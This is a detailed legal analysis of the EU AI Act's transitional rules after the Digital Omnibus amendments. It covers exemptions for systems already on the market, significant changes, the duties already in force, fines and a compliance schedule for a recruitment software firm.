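The first sale must also be genuine, so a contract for an unfinished program should not count. Trial releases are harder to judge. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes "private previews" that developers offer to selected business customers. It is unclear whether a preview is still testing or already places the system on the market. Developers normally prefer to call it testing, because that delays their duties, but in November 2027 they would have a reason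 to argue that it places the system on the market.

### What counts as a significant change

The Act does not define "significant changes in their designs", but Article 3(23) defines a similar term, "substantial modification". This is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 or alters the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that such a change turns a compliant system into a legally new one that needs a new assessment.

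Recital 177 of the original Act describes a significant change as "equivalent in substance" to a substantial modification. It also refers to changes in "design or intended purpose", whereas Article 111(2) mentions only design.

One weakness of the comparison is that an exempt system has never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so its provider cannot have planned any changes in one. Taken literally, the definition would end the exemption with the first update that affected accuracy or bias. It would be more workable to ask whether the provider had already planned the change in its own documents before the cut-off. But then a provider could write a very broad plan that nobody checks.

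The Blue Guide offers another test. As Schnurr summarises it, a modification is substantial if it calls for extra safeguards because the product now goes beyond what its maker first assessed, poses a new danger or has become riskier. This test suits exempt systems better because the provider needs only some record of the original risks, not an earlier assessment under the AI Act.

**A bug fix** should rarely end the exemption. Suppose the CV program misreads names with accents and the firm repairs it. The program now works as designed, even if different applicants reach the shortlist. Under the Blue Guide, software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. One sentence of recital 39 seems stricter, since it allows further sales only while the design "remains unchanged", but under the binding article the exemption ends only after a significant change.

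It is harder to say whether retraining on new data counts as a change in design. In one of Schnurr's examples, a personnel department regularly retrains its screening system on the last 12 months of applications, which may change how accurate the system is for different demographic groups. The provider can argue that the design is the same because only the data is newer. An authority can reply that the Act's rules on bias are meant to catch such changes in accuracy.

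According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), retraining is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Hacker and Holweg that looks instead at the extent of the change. They treat minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, but extensive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from feedback as substantial. On either view, a system would probably keep its exemption if the provider retrained it yearly on the same kind of data, by a method documented before the cut-off. It would probably lose the exemption if the provider added video interviews to the data.

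**Replacing the underlying model** will usually be a significant change. Schnurr describes a vendor that swaps the general-purpose model inside a hiring system for a newer version, which noticeably affects the system's accuracy. A broad enough conformity assessment might have covered the swap in advance, but an exempt system has had no such assessment, and the new model may make errors that nobody has tested for. Recital 128 of the Act lists a change of "software architecture" as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

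This limits how long many exemptions can last. Companies that offer language models regularly retire old versions, so a hiring program that relies on such a model will eventually need a new one. A bank that scores borrowers with its own statistical model can leave it unchanged for much longer.

A new use can count as a significant change even if the code stays the same. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer starts using its system for screening job applicants to choose employees for promotion as well. Annex III lists recruitment and promotion decisions separately, and Schnurr considers it safe to assume that a move from one listed use to another is substantial. The provider could object that Article 111(2) mentions only design. But Recital 177 supports an authority that counts the new use as a significant change, and if new uses didn't count, an exempt system could take on more high-risk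 uses indefinitely. It is less clear whether extending the system from shop-floor jobs to all vacancies would be a significant change, because the listed use stays the same.

If the retailer makes this change itself, it becomes the provider under Article 25. The original firm's other customers keep their exemption. If an employer starts using a chatbot to rate staff in 2028, the exemption probably does not cover it if it was not high-risk before the cut-off, because Article 111(2) applies only to high-risk systems.

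**A system that keeps learning** after sale changes without its provider deciding to change it. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that has been assessed are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The provider of an exempt system could argue that its design never changes because learning is part of that design. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the Commission has not yet addressed whether gradual drift counts as "foreseen" when its limits are known but its direction is unpredictable.

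If the provider's argument succeeds, a program sold in 2027 could rank applicants quite differently by 2030 without ever having to pass a check under the Act. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic review of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to companies' work. The review would be especially useful for exempt systems, whose providers do not have to follow the Act's rules on monitoring after sale.

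A system can also behave differently because something outside it has changed. In Schnurr's hospital example, one company recalibrates a program that estimates the risk of surgery. Another company's alarm for patients on the ward uses those estimates and may become less reliable. The alarm would keep its exemption because its own design has not changed.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification repeat the rule in Article 111(2) without explaining what a significant change is. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists substantial modification as a topic for planned guidelines. Those will be of limited help to providers of exempt systems unless they also explain how to judge a change when there was no initial assessment.

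### Public authorities and EU databases

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. Parliament and Council kept this date when they moved the cut-off. A company that sells a benefits-assessment program to a city on 30 November 2027 therefore has two years and eight months to make it comply. A company selling just before the old cut-off would have had four years.

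The scope of this deadline is not always clear. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations apply it to systems used on behalf of public authorities as well. Article 111(2) mentions only use "by" authorities, whereas several entries in Annex III cover use by authorities "or on behalf of" them. A private contractor that checks benefits claims for a city could use this difference to argue that the permanent exemption applies, so the city should settle the question in its contract.

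A provider that sells the same program to companies and town halls has to prepare at least the public-sector version for 2030. Updating both may be cheaper than maintaining two versions, in which case private customers would benefit too.

Under Article 111(1), AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems for borders, migration and policing have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they were in service before 2 August 2027. These systems include the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to look for wanted people, and Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' fingerprints. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) gives 31 December 2030 as the date for public authorities, but that date is for these components.

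Parliament and Council did not change this cut-off, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows by printing the old and new wording together. The cut-off now fits badly with the start date of the rules for Annex III systems, because it originally came a year after that date and now comes four months before it.

A face-matching component that enters service in one of these databases on 1 October 2027 would miss the August 2027 cut-off in Article 111(1), but the high-risk rules would not apply yet. Article 111(2) covers systems "other than the systems referred to in paragraph 1". If that phrase means only the components that meet the cut-off, the new component falls under Article 111(2) and has until 2 August 2030 to comply, because public authorities will use it. If the phrase means all components of these databases, neither paragraph covers the new component, and it must comply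 from 2 December 2027.

The first reading is more convincing, because the cut-off is part of the description in paragraph 1. Even so, the component would have to comply almost five months before one that entered service in July 2027. Few components are likely to enter service in those four months, but Parliament and Council could have avoided the problem by moving this cut-off too.

### The incentive to launch early

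EDRi and its partners call the exemption a "counter-productive incentive" to launch systems before the deadline. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that it was "a loophole" most attractive to companies with the riskiest systems, because they have the most duties to avoid. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, pointed out that a hiring system launched before December 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely.

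An applicant rejected by an exempt program in 2031 would still lack the Act's protection, more than three years after the rules began to apply. This weakens the Commission's description of the postponement as a delay in the Act's benefits.

Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, expects that "a large part" of the high-risk systems launched before December 2027 will never have to comply. His prediction will be hard to check because exempt systems do not have to appear in the EU database. Many hiring tools will probably lose the exemption when they need a new model. Some customers will also demand compliant products, which makes an early launch less attractive. The exemption is likely to last longest for products that seldom change, such as lift controllers and simple credit scorers.

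The arguments for the exemption are legal certainty and cost. In recital 177, the EU's legislators said they wanted to give companies time to adapt and to let people continue using existing systems. Without an exemption, the maker of an older medical scanner might have to reconstruct records of training data it no longer has and find a notified body with time to test the device. The maker might instead stop supporting the scanner, leaving hospitals to replace a working machine.

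Schnurr warns that if authorities interpret "significant" too broadly, recertification costs would discourage companies from improving their systems. But the exemption has a similar effect. Under the Blue Guide, a company with a compliant product does not have to repeat tests on parts that a modification doesn't affect. A company with an exempt system has no earlier tests under the Act to rely on, so its first significant improvement brings all the high-risk duties at once. The company therefore has a financial reason to keep an older model even if a newer one would make its CV program less biased.

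Legal certainty is a good reason to protect units that customers have already bought, but a weaker reason to exempt 5,000 copies the provider has not yet sold. It also does not require an indefinite exemption. The other transitional rules in Article 111 all have end dates. General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, and providers of older systems that generate text or images had four months to start marking their output. Parliament and Council could have given private companies the 2030 deadline that already applies to systems for public authorities.

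## Duties that were not postponed to 2027 or 2028

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but most other parts of the AI Act already apply, even to companies whose high-risk deadline is a year or more away. For example, a supermarket chain that uses a CV-sorting program has had a duty concerning its recruiters' knowledge of AI since February 2025. If a chatbot interviews the chain's applicants, its provider has had to make sure since August 2026 that applicants know they are talking to a machine.

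### February 2025: the first bans and staff knowledge of AI

The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One of them covers emotion recognition at work, and the European Commission's guidelines on the bans, published two days later, extend it to job applicants. Software that rates applicants' nervousness from their faces is therefore already illegal, outside the exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and a company selling it cannot treat it as a high-risk product with a deadline in December 2027.

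The duty on staff knowledge, which the Act calls "AI literacy", began on the same day. Providers and deployers originally had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of knowledge. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to take measures that support its development, and the European Parliament and Council added that nobody has to guarantee a specific level for any individual. The supermarket chain could comply by explaining to its recruiters how the program ranks people and where it tends to go wrong, without testing them afterwards.

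In its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a presentation to national officials, the European Commission objected that the original duty was vague yet enforceable through fines. It had considered keeping the duty without penalties, but thought this would undermine the aim. Parliament and the Council kept the duty binding but lowered its standard. They changed it six days before general enforcement of the Act began, so there was little chance of the stricter version being enforced. From December 2027, Article 26(2) will impose a firmer rule on deployers of high-risk systems, requiring them to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

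### August 2025: general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2025, companies that release general-purpose models have had to document them, give technical information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce that risk, protect the models against attacks and report serious incidents.

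A business that adapts someone else's model can take on some of these duties. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* explains that this depends on how much the business modifies the model and controls the result.

The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules in the first year, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can now demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. It still prefers "technical compliance dialogues", in which its AI Office discusses problems with the provider, and intends to use the stronger powers when those talks are not enough.

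### August 2026: chatbots, deepfakes and content marking

The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* describes the separate duties they place on providers and deployers. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark AI-generated content. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

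Marking and labelling are separate duties. Labels, such as a caption under a deepfake video, are meant for people, while marks allow detection software to recognise content as artificial. To mark an image, the provider might hide a watermark in its pixels or attach signed information about its origin. A watermark can survive a screenshot, which removes attached information, but heavy editing may weaken it, so it makes sense to use both. The Act requires marking to be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible.

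Routine spelling and grammar corrections made with AI are an exception to the duty to mark, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*.

Under the Official Journal text, providers had to mark their systems' output from 2 August 2026, with extra time until 2 December only for systems already on the market before 2 August. The provider of an image generator launched on 20 July therefore had until 2 December, while the provider of one launched on 5 August had to mark its output from the first day. Recital 38 of the Digital Omnibus confirms that the grace period is four months, although the Council's press release gives it as three. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the mistaken impression that the whole marking duty moved to December.

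The grace period also covered only marking. An advertising agency that made a deepfake with the older generator in September 2026 had to label the video, even though the generator's provider did not yet have to mark it.

Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that nobody has to go back and mark or label output from before 2 August 2026. The same should hold for unmarked images that older generators produced during the grace period, since their providers were not yet in breach. Detection tools will therefore miss much artificial content even if every provider now complies, and a missing mark is only weak evidence that content is not artificial.

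Companies had more help with these rules than with the high-risk ones, though it came late. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Its final guidelines followed on 20 July, less than two weeks before the rules began to apply. Around 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have assessed the code as adequate for showing compliance. This assessment carries less legal weight than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. Parliament and Council state in recital 41 that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so an authority can still find fault with a company that follows the code.

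### December 2026: sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material

The newest ban has applied to both old and new systems since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material showing an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented to it, as well as child sexual abuse material. Consent is irrelevant for child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even if the child does not exist.

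An app built to undress people in photographs without their consent is banned outright. A general image generator is not intended for this use, but its provider still breaks the law if the generator lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images out of it without significant technical modification. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. The preamble adds cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Providers must also respond when they observe or learn of misuse.

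The law is unclear about how well the safeguards have to work. The binding article requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, whereas recital 12 also accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The recital's standard is more realistic, because no provider can promise that a determined user will never get round a filter. Guidelines could settle this, but they are not final. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027.

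The ban works mainly by removing the tools from the market. Deployers break it only if they use a system in order to make such material, so accidental output does not count. The ban also does not cover edits that leave a person's exposure unchanged, such as a new background. For child abuse material, it exempts police work and safety testing that national law permits. Private users are not deployers, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home does not breach the AI Act, although criminal law may well apply.

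### August 2027: regulatory sandboxes

Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) running by 2 August 2027, either alone or jointly with other countries. If a company follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaches of the AI Act during the tests.

This deadline applies to governments, not companies. It was postponed by one year, from 2 August 2026. If a country waits until the last day to open its sandbox, a start-up would have four months to test a recruitment tool in it before the high-risk rules apply. The AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises.

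### High-risk duties without high-risk systems

Parliament and Council postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but kept the general date of 2 August 2026 for several other rules about high-risk systems. These include the rules on conformity assessment and registration (Section 5), monitoring after sale (Article 72), reporting serious incidents (Article 73) and the right to an explanation of a decision (Article 86). Read on their own, these rules have applied since that date.

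Suppose the provider of a CV-sorting program discovers in March 2027 that the program has been rejecting almost everyone over 55. Under the Act, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, including equal treatment, is a "serious incident". Article 73 would normally require the provider to report the incident as soon as it had established a link with the program, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The duty to report in March 2027 depends on whether the program is already a high-risk system.

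The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to national officials on 15 December 2025, explains that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. It says that duties elsewhere in the Act, such as those in Article 86, may formally apply but "do not yet have practical effect", because nobody is subject to them. The Commission was describing its own proposal, and its view does not bind the courts. But the final law postpones the same three sections, so the same reasoning applies.

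Other public bodies reach the same conclusion less precisely. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for incident reporting. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, writes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the provisions defining the legal framework for high-risk systems are postponed. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still shows 2 August 2026, which is correct for the article itself but misleading for anyone who wants to know when to start reporting.

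The case for the Commission's view is strongest for conformity assessment, because there is nothing to assess until the requirements in Section 2 apply. Registration also has little basis until Article 6 applies, because providers register a system either as high-risk or as exempt under Article 6(3), and Article 6 defines both categories.

Articles 73 and 86 do not mention Section 2, so a rejected job applicant could also argue that they are entitled to an explanation now. Article 86 refers to a high-risk system "listed in Annex III", and the annex, which includes CV-sorting, was not postponed. The difficulty is that the annex describes its entries as high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(2)", which was postponed.

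The applicant could also point out that Parliament and Council do not always use the term so strictly. In recital 9, they explain that Article 4a, which permits the use of sensitive data to look for bias, should help providers of high-risk systems prepare for the rules. That assumes such providers exist before the rules apply. However, Article 4a only permits providers to prepare, whereas a duty backed by penalties needs a clear legal basis. The deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans also supports the strict reading. It falls on 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk date, and would make little sense if providers had needed those plans since August 2026.

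The Commission's reading is therefore the better one, although Article 113 does not state it clearly. These duties will take effect with the postponed ones, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems to which the Act applies directly. An authority would struggle to defend a fine for an unreported incident in March 2027.

The separate incident rule for the most advanced general-purpose models is not subject to this uncertainty and has applied since August 2025. The European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance on Article 73 that this duty comes from Article 55.

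### A rejected applicant in 2027

In March 2027, a 58-year-old applies for a job at the supermarket chain. The program gives her a low score, and she receives a rejection the same evening. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, but Article 2(7) leaves data protection law in force, and the EU's equality laws still apply.

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the chain generally may not make such a decision by automated means alone. It may do so if, for example, she explicitly consents, but she can then demand that a person review the decision. The chain cannot avoid the rule just by having a recruiter click "confirm". In the 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, and the same reasoning fits a score for job applicants.

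If Article 22 applies, she can also ask how the program reached its result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. The chain can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover for breaching these rights, which is more than the AI Act's maximum fine for breaching high-risk duties.

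Her position is weaker if a recruiter actually weighed her application and used the score as one factor among several. She can still ask for a copy of her data, but the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions probably does not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for this situation because it covers decisions people make based on a high-risk system's output. The drafting gap and the delay therefore put her at a practical disadvantage.

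Equality law applies whether a person or a program made the decision. The EU's 2000 directive on equal treatment in employment bans age discrimination, including apparently neutral criteria that put older people at a particular disadvantage without good reason. A program that marks applicants down for a long gap since their last course might be using such a criterion. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, the chain has to prove that there was none. It cannot blame the software company, because the chain made the hiring decision.

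Those facts are hard to find. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice rejected a woman for a job as a software developer, and she wanted to know whether it had hired someone else and on what criteria. The Court held that she had no right to the information, but that a national court could take the company's refusal into account. An applicant ranked by a program has the same problem, and usually cannot compare her score with anyone else's.

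From December 2027, new programs will come with technical documentation and bias checks that could supply such evidence. In March 2027, the provider may already use sensitive data to look for bias under Article 4a, but Article 10 does not yet require it to check for bias. An equality body can ask the market surveillance authority for documents kept under the AI Act, but few will exist for a hiring tool then. National law may offer more, because Article 2(11), as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, allows member states to keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better.

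She can also complain to the market surveillance authority if the chain broke a part of the Act that already applies, for example by analysing her emotions in a video interview.

### Maximum fines and when they start

For most companies, the maximum fine is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the amounts for the two rules that took effect on 2 December 2026. The other amounts come from Articles 99 and 101 of the Act.

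| Breach | Maximum fine | Possible from |
|---|---|---|
| The first eight bans | €35 million or 7% | 2 August 2025 under the penalty rules; general enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| The ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | €35 million or 7% | 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency rules | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |
| General-purpose model rules | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2026; 2 August 2027 for models released before August 2025 |
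| High-risk duties, Annex III systems | €15 million or 3% | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I systems under Section A | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2028 |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | As for the first eight bans |
| Duty on staff knowledge of AI | Set by national law; €15 million or 3% if the AI Office imposes it | 2 August 2026 |

Some sources date enforcement of the first eight bans to 2025 and others to 2026, because the Act's chapter on penalties began to apply on 2 August 2025 but the powers authorities need to investigate came a year later. Many countries were not ready even then. The Future of Privacy Forum found in summer 2026 that only a few, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had notified the Commission of their central contact point for supervision.

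The national authorities' delay matters less for many well-known chatbots, because the Digital Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can fine these companies for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including the duty on staff knowledge, for which Article 99 sets no maximum fine. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company obey an order.

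For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. The Digital Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees, except for breaches of the bans. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks a fine of up to €3 million for failing to mark its output, but up to €35 million for selling a nudification app.

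## Planning the work back from the new dates

In early December 2026, providers have about 12 months until the high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems and about 20 months until they apply to Annex I systems. Providers can do most of the work at their own pace, but they cannot control when the missing standards and the Commission's guidance appear, or whether a notified body has time for their system if it needs an outside assessment.

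### The provider's work in order

The Act arranges its duties by subject, so companies have to work out the sequence themselves. Compliance Kit's *Conformity Assessment (Article 43 EU AI Act)*, a vendor's guide, begins its example of a recruitment tool with the technical documentation. It makes more sense to write that later, because it has to report the results of the risk and data work. A practical order is:

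1. Inventory: list every AI system the company sells, with its version, the model inside it and the uses that the sales material promises.
2. Classification: compare each system with Annexes I and III and note its date from Article 113.
3. Risk management (Article 9): work out who could be harmed and how, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and choose the test metrics before testing.
4. Data checks (Article 10): establish where the data came from, which groups it under-represents and whether the results are biased. Article 4a already allows the use of sensitive data for this, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job.
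5. Technical documentation (Article 11): describe the design, data, tests and human oversight. Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to provide.
6. Quality management (Article 17): set up procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and incidents. This work should start early and run alongside the other steps.
7. Conformity assessment (Article 43): check the system and the quality management against the Act, or have a notified body do so.
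8. Declaration (Article 47): sign the EU declaration of conformity, keep it for ten years and add the CE marking.
9. Registration (Article 49): for most Annex III systems, enter the company and the system in the EU database before the first sale.
10. Monitoring after sale (Article 72): collect data on how the system performs in use, and correct faults.

Monitoring comes last, but the plan for it is part of the technical documentation, so the provider has to write it before the assessment.

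A provider that builds on someone else's model should also contact the supplier early. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement on the information and technical access the provider will get, and under the Digital Omnibus, breaches of this duty can be fined. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but this exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. A firm that downloaded a free language model may therefore need an agreement with a developer it has never dealt with.

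### The deployer's shorter list

A supermarket chain that buys a CV-sorting program should first find out which of its systems are high-risk and ask each provider when a compliant version will be available. The chain does not have to document or certify the program, but under Article 26 it must follow the provider's instructions and appoint competent people to oversee the program. It must also make sure any data it feeds in suits the program's purpose, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it sees a risk, it must tell the provider and the authority and stop using the program.

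The chain must also tell applicants that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If it uses AI to manage its existing staff, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. Public authorities must also register their use, and may not use a system that its provider has not registered.

Most private employers do not have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, such as schools and hospitals, must carry one out for all Annex III systems except those in critical infrastructure. Anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, must do so too. The supermarket chain therefore does not need an assessment for its CV program, but a city that hires with the same program does.

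Before first using the program, the city must describe how it will use the program, how often and for how long, who will be affected, and what harm they could suffer. It must also explain who will oversee the program and what will happen if something goes wrong, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. If the city already has a data protection impact assessment, the European Union's Digital Omnibus lets it refer to that assessment or copy from it. The AI Office's questionnaire for this task is still a draft, but the city can begin without the questionnaire because Article 27 lists the required contents.

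### Who assesses the system

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, the provider assesses its own system. The provider checks that its quality management meets Article 17, that the documentation shows compliance with Articles 8 to 15, and that its development process and monitoring match the documentation. Nobody has to approve the result before sale, although an authority can demand the documents later.

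A provider of a biometric system, such as software that searches camera footage for faces, may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If neither exists, or if it has applied only part of a standard, the provider must go to a notified body. When standards are late, a CV-sorting firm can still assess itself, though it loses the presumption of conformity.

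The Act is unclear about which route applies if the cybersecurity standard is ready but the data standard is not. A cautious biometric provider would assume that it needs a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

Makers of products covered by Section A of Annex I follow the conformity assessment procedure in their own product law, with the AI requirements added. If a notified body is involved, it can ask for access to the training and test data. Emergency triage software falls under both Annex I and Annex III, so by December 2027, eight months before other device makers, its provider may need a notified body that can assess AI.

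*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) notes that scholars object to leaving outside assessment to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. Self-assessment is even less independent, so for most Annex III systems the protection depends on inspections after sale.

### Whether today's notified bodies can assess AI in August 2028

Parliament and Council amended Article 43(3) to let a body already notified under a Section A product law temporarily assess high-risk AI in the products that law covers. An authority must already have checked the body's independence and competence against parts of Article 31 of the AI Act.

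Recital 18 limits this power to "18 months from 27 July 2026", which would end it on 27 January 2028. The AI Act's requirements for lifts, toys and medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, so on that reading the power would run out six months before most product makers needed it. Its only compulsory use would be for systems under both annexes, during the eight weeks after 2 December 2027.

The binding article contains no such limit. It provides that these bodies "shall apply for designation" by 28 January 2028, but it does not end their power on that day. The better reading is that a body that applies in time can keep assessing AI while the authorities consider its application. A recital cannot add an expiry date that the article leaves out, and an interim arrangement that ended six months short would serve little purpose. The opposite view has some support, because Parliament and Council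 evidently had a period of 18 months in mind. The article also does not specify what happens to a body that misses the date or whose application fails.

A lift maker should not risk its product on this argument. It can ask its notified body now to confirm in writing whether the body meets the conditions in Article 43(3) and when it will apply.

New designations may come slowly. Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, warned in May 2026 that designation procedures could start only after further EU and national measures, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices. Team-NB's members would benefit from a simpler procedure, but the sequence it describes is hard to dispute. The Digital Omnibus allows a single application under both the AI Act and the product law, but only where the product law provides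 for one.

It is unclear how many bodies member states have designated so far. Compliance Kit gives a figure of three for Germany in April 2026, but this is difficult to reconcile with Team-NB's account a month later and needs checking against the Commission's official list. A total would be of limited use, because a body may assess only the types of AI in its designation, which are identified by codes in the new Annex XIV. For example, a provider of face-search software needs a body with both the code for remote biometric identification and the code for systems that process images and video.

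### When help is due

The Digital Omnibus sets two deadlines in 2027 for Commission guidance. Guidelines on fitting the Act's requirements into product makers' existing systems are due by 1 August, a year and a day before the Annex I date. Guidance on monitoring after sale, with a template, is due by 2 September, three months before the Annex III date.

Three months is a short time, because the monitoring plan must be in the documentation when the provider assesses its system. But the template will be voluntary, so a provider can write its plan first and compare it with the template in September.

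The Commission may also be late. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that the classification guidelines had missed a deadline for the second time. The draft appeared 106 days after the date set in the Act. If the monitoring guidance is equally late, it will come out in mid-December 2027, after the rules have begun to apply. There is no legal deadline for other help, such as the simplified documentation form and the guidelines on simpler quality management for small and medium-sized companies.

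It is harder to predict when the standards will be ready. The draft on risk management is at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies collect comments. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026. The quality management standard, EN 18286, took about 11 months from the start of its enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, the risk management standard would be cited in about August 2027.

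The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft cybersecurity standard, gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. The European Commission reviews each standard before citing it. That took at least 11 weeks for EN 18286, so prEN 18282 could plausibly be cited in April 2027. Publication could come later than forecast, since the enquiry on this draft began in May 2026, more than eight months late.

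### A schedule for a recruitment software firm

Suppose an independent firm with 180 employees sells a program that ranks CVs. The current version is already on the market and exempt, but the firm plans to replace the language model inside it, which will probably end the exemption. It wants to launch the new version on 2 December 2027.

The step lengths in this schedule are assumptions, and a firm with poor records of its training data would need longer. The deadlines are the ones given above.

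| Month | The firm's work | Outside date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Inventory and classification | Final classification guidelines planned by the end of the year |
| January 2027 | Comparison with EN 18286; talks with the model supplier | Cybersecurity standard forecast for 12 January |
| February | Risk management: possible harms, acceptable risk, test metrics | |
| March | Data checks; signed agreement with the supplier | |
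| April | Data checks, including tests for bias | Cybersecurity standard may be cited |
| May | Corrections to the data and the program | |
| June | Main round of tests | |
| July | Technical documentation, instructions for customers, draft monitoring plan | |
| August | Comparison with the risk management standard | Standard may be cited |
| September | Repeat of affected tests; final monitoring plan | Monitoring guidance due on 2 September |
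| October | Conformity assessment | |
| November | Corrections, declaration, CE marking and registration | |
| 2 December | Launch and start of monitoring | High-risk rules apply |

The firm works on quality management from January to October. It can start straight away because EN 18286 is finished and, as CEN-CENELEC notes, not specific to any sector. The firm has fewer than 250 employees and no partner or linked enterprises, so it may also simplify some elements if its turnover or balance sheet is small enough.

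The firm holds August and September in reserve for the standards. If no standard arrives, it can use those weeks to deal with any other problems that have come up.

### If the standards arrive in mid-2027

Risk management would be the first step to fail. The firm does this work in February, six months before the standard is likely to be cited, and nearly everything later builds on it. Suppose the firm has measured how often the program rejects suitable applicants, then uses the final standard and finds a risk it had missed, such as recruiters trusting a high score too readily. The June tests would have measured the wrong things or too little. The firm would have to revise the risk file, repeat some tests with recruiters and rewrite part of the documentation.

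The reserve should cover a limited revision of this kind, but not starting over. If the firm had to repeat all the work from February to June, it would finish the whole process around mid-April 2028.

A firm that waits for the standard before starting its risk work would also finish in mid-April, because it would start in mid-August 2027 and the steps from risk management to registration take eight months without the two reserve months. In the worst case, then, the firm that starts early spends money on repeated work but loses no time. Unlike the firm that waits, it can also launch in December using its own method and adopt the standard afterwards, because recruitment software does not need a notified body.

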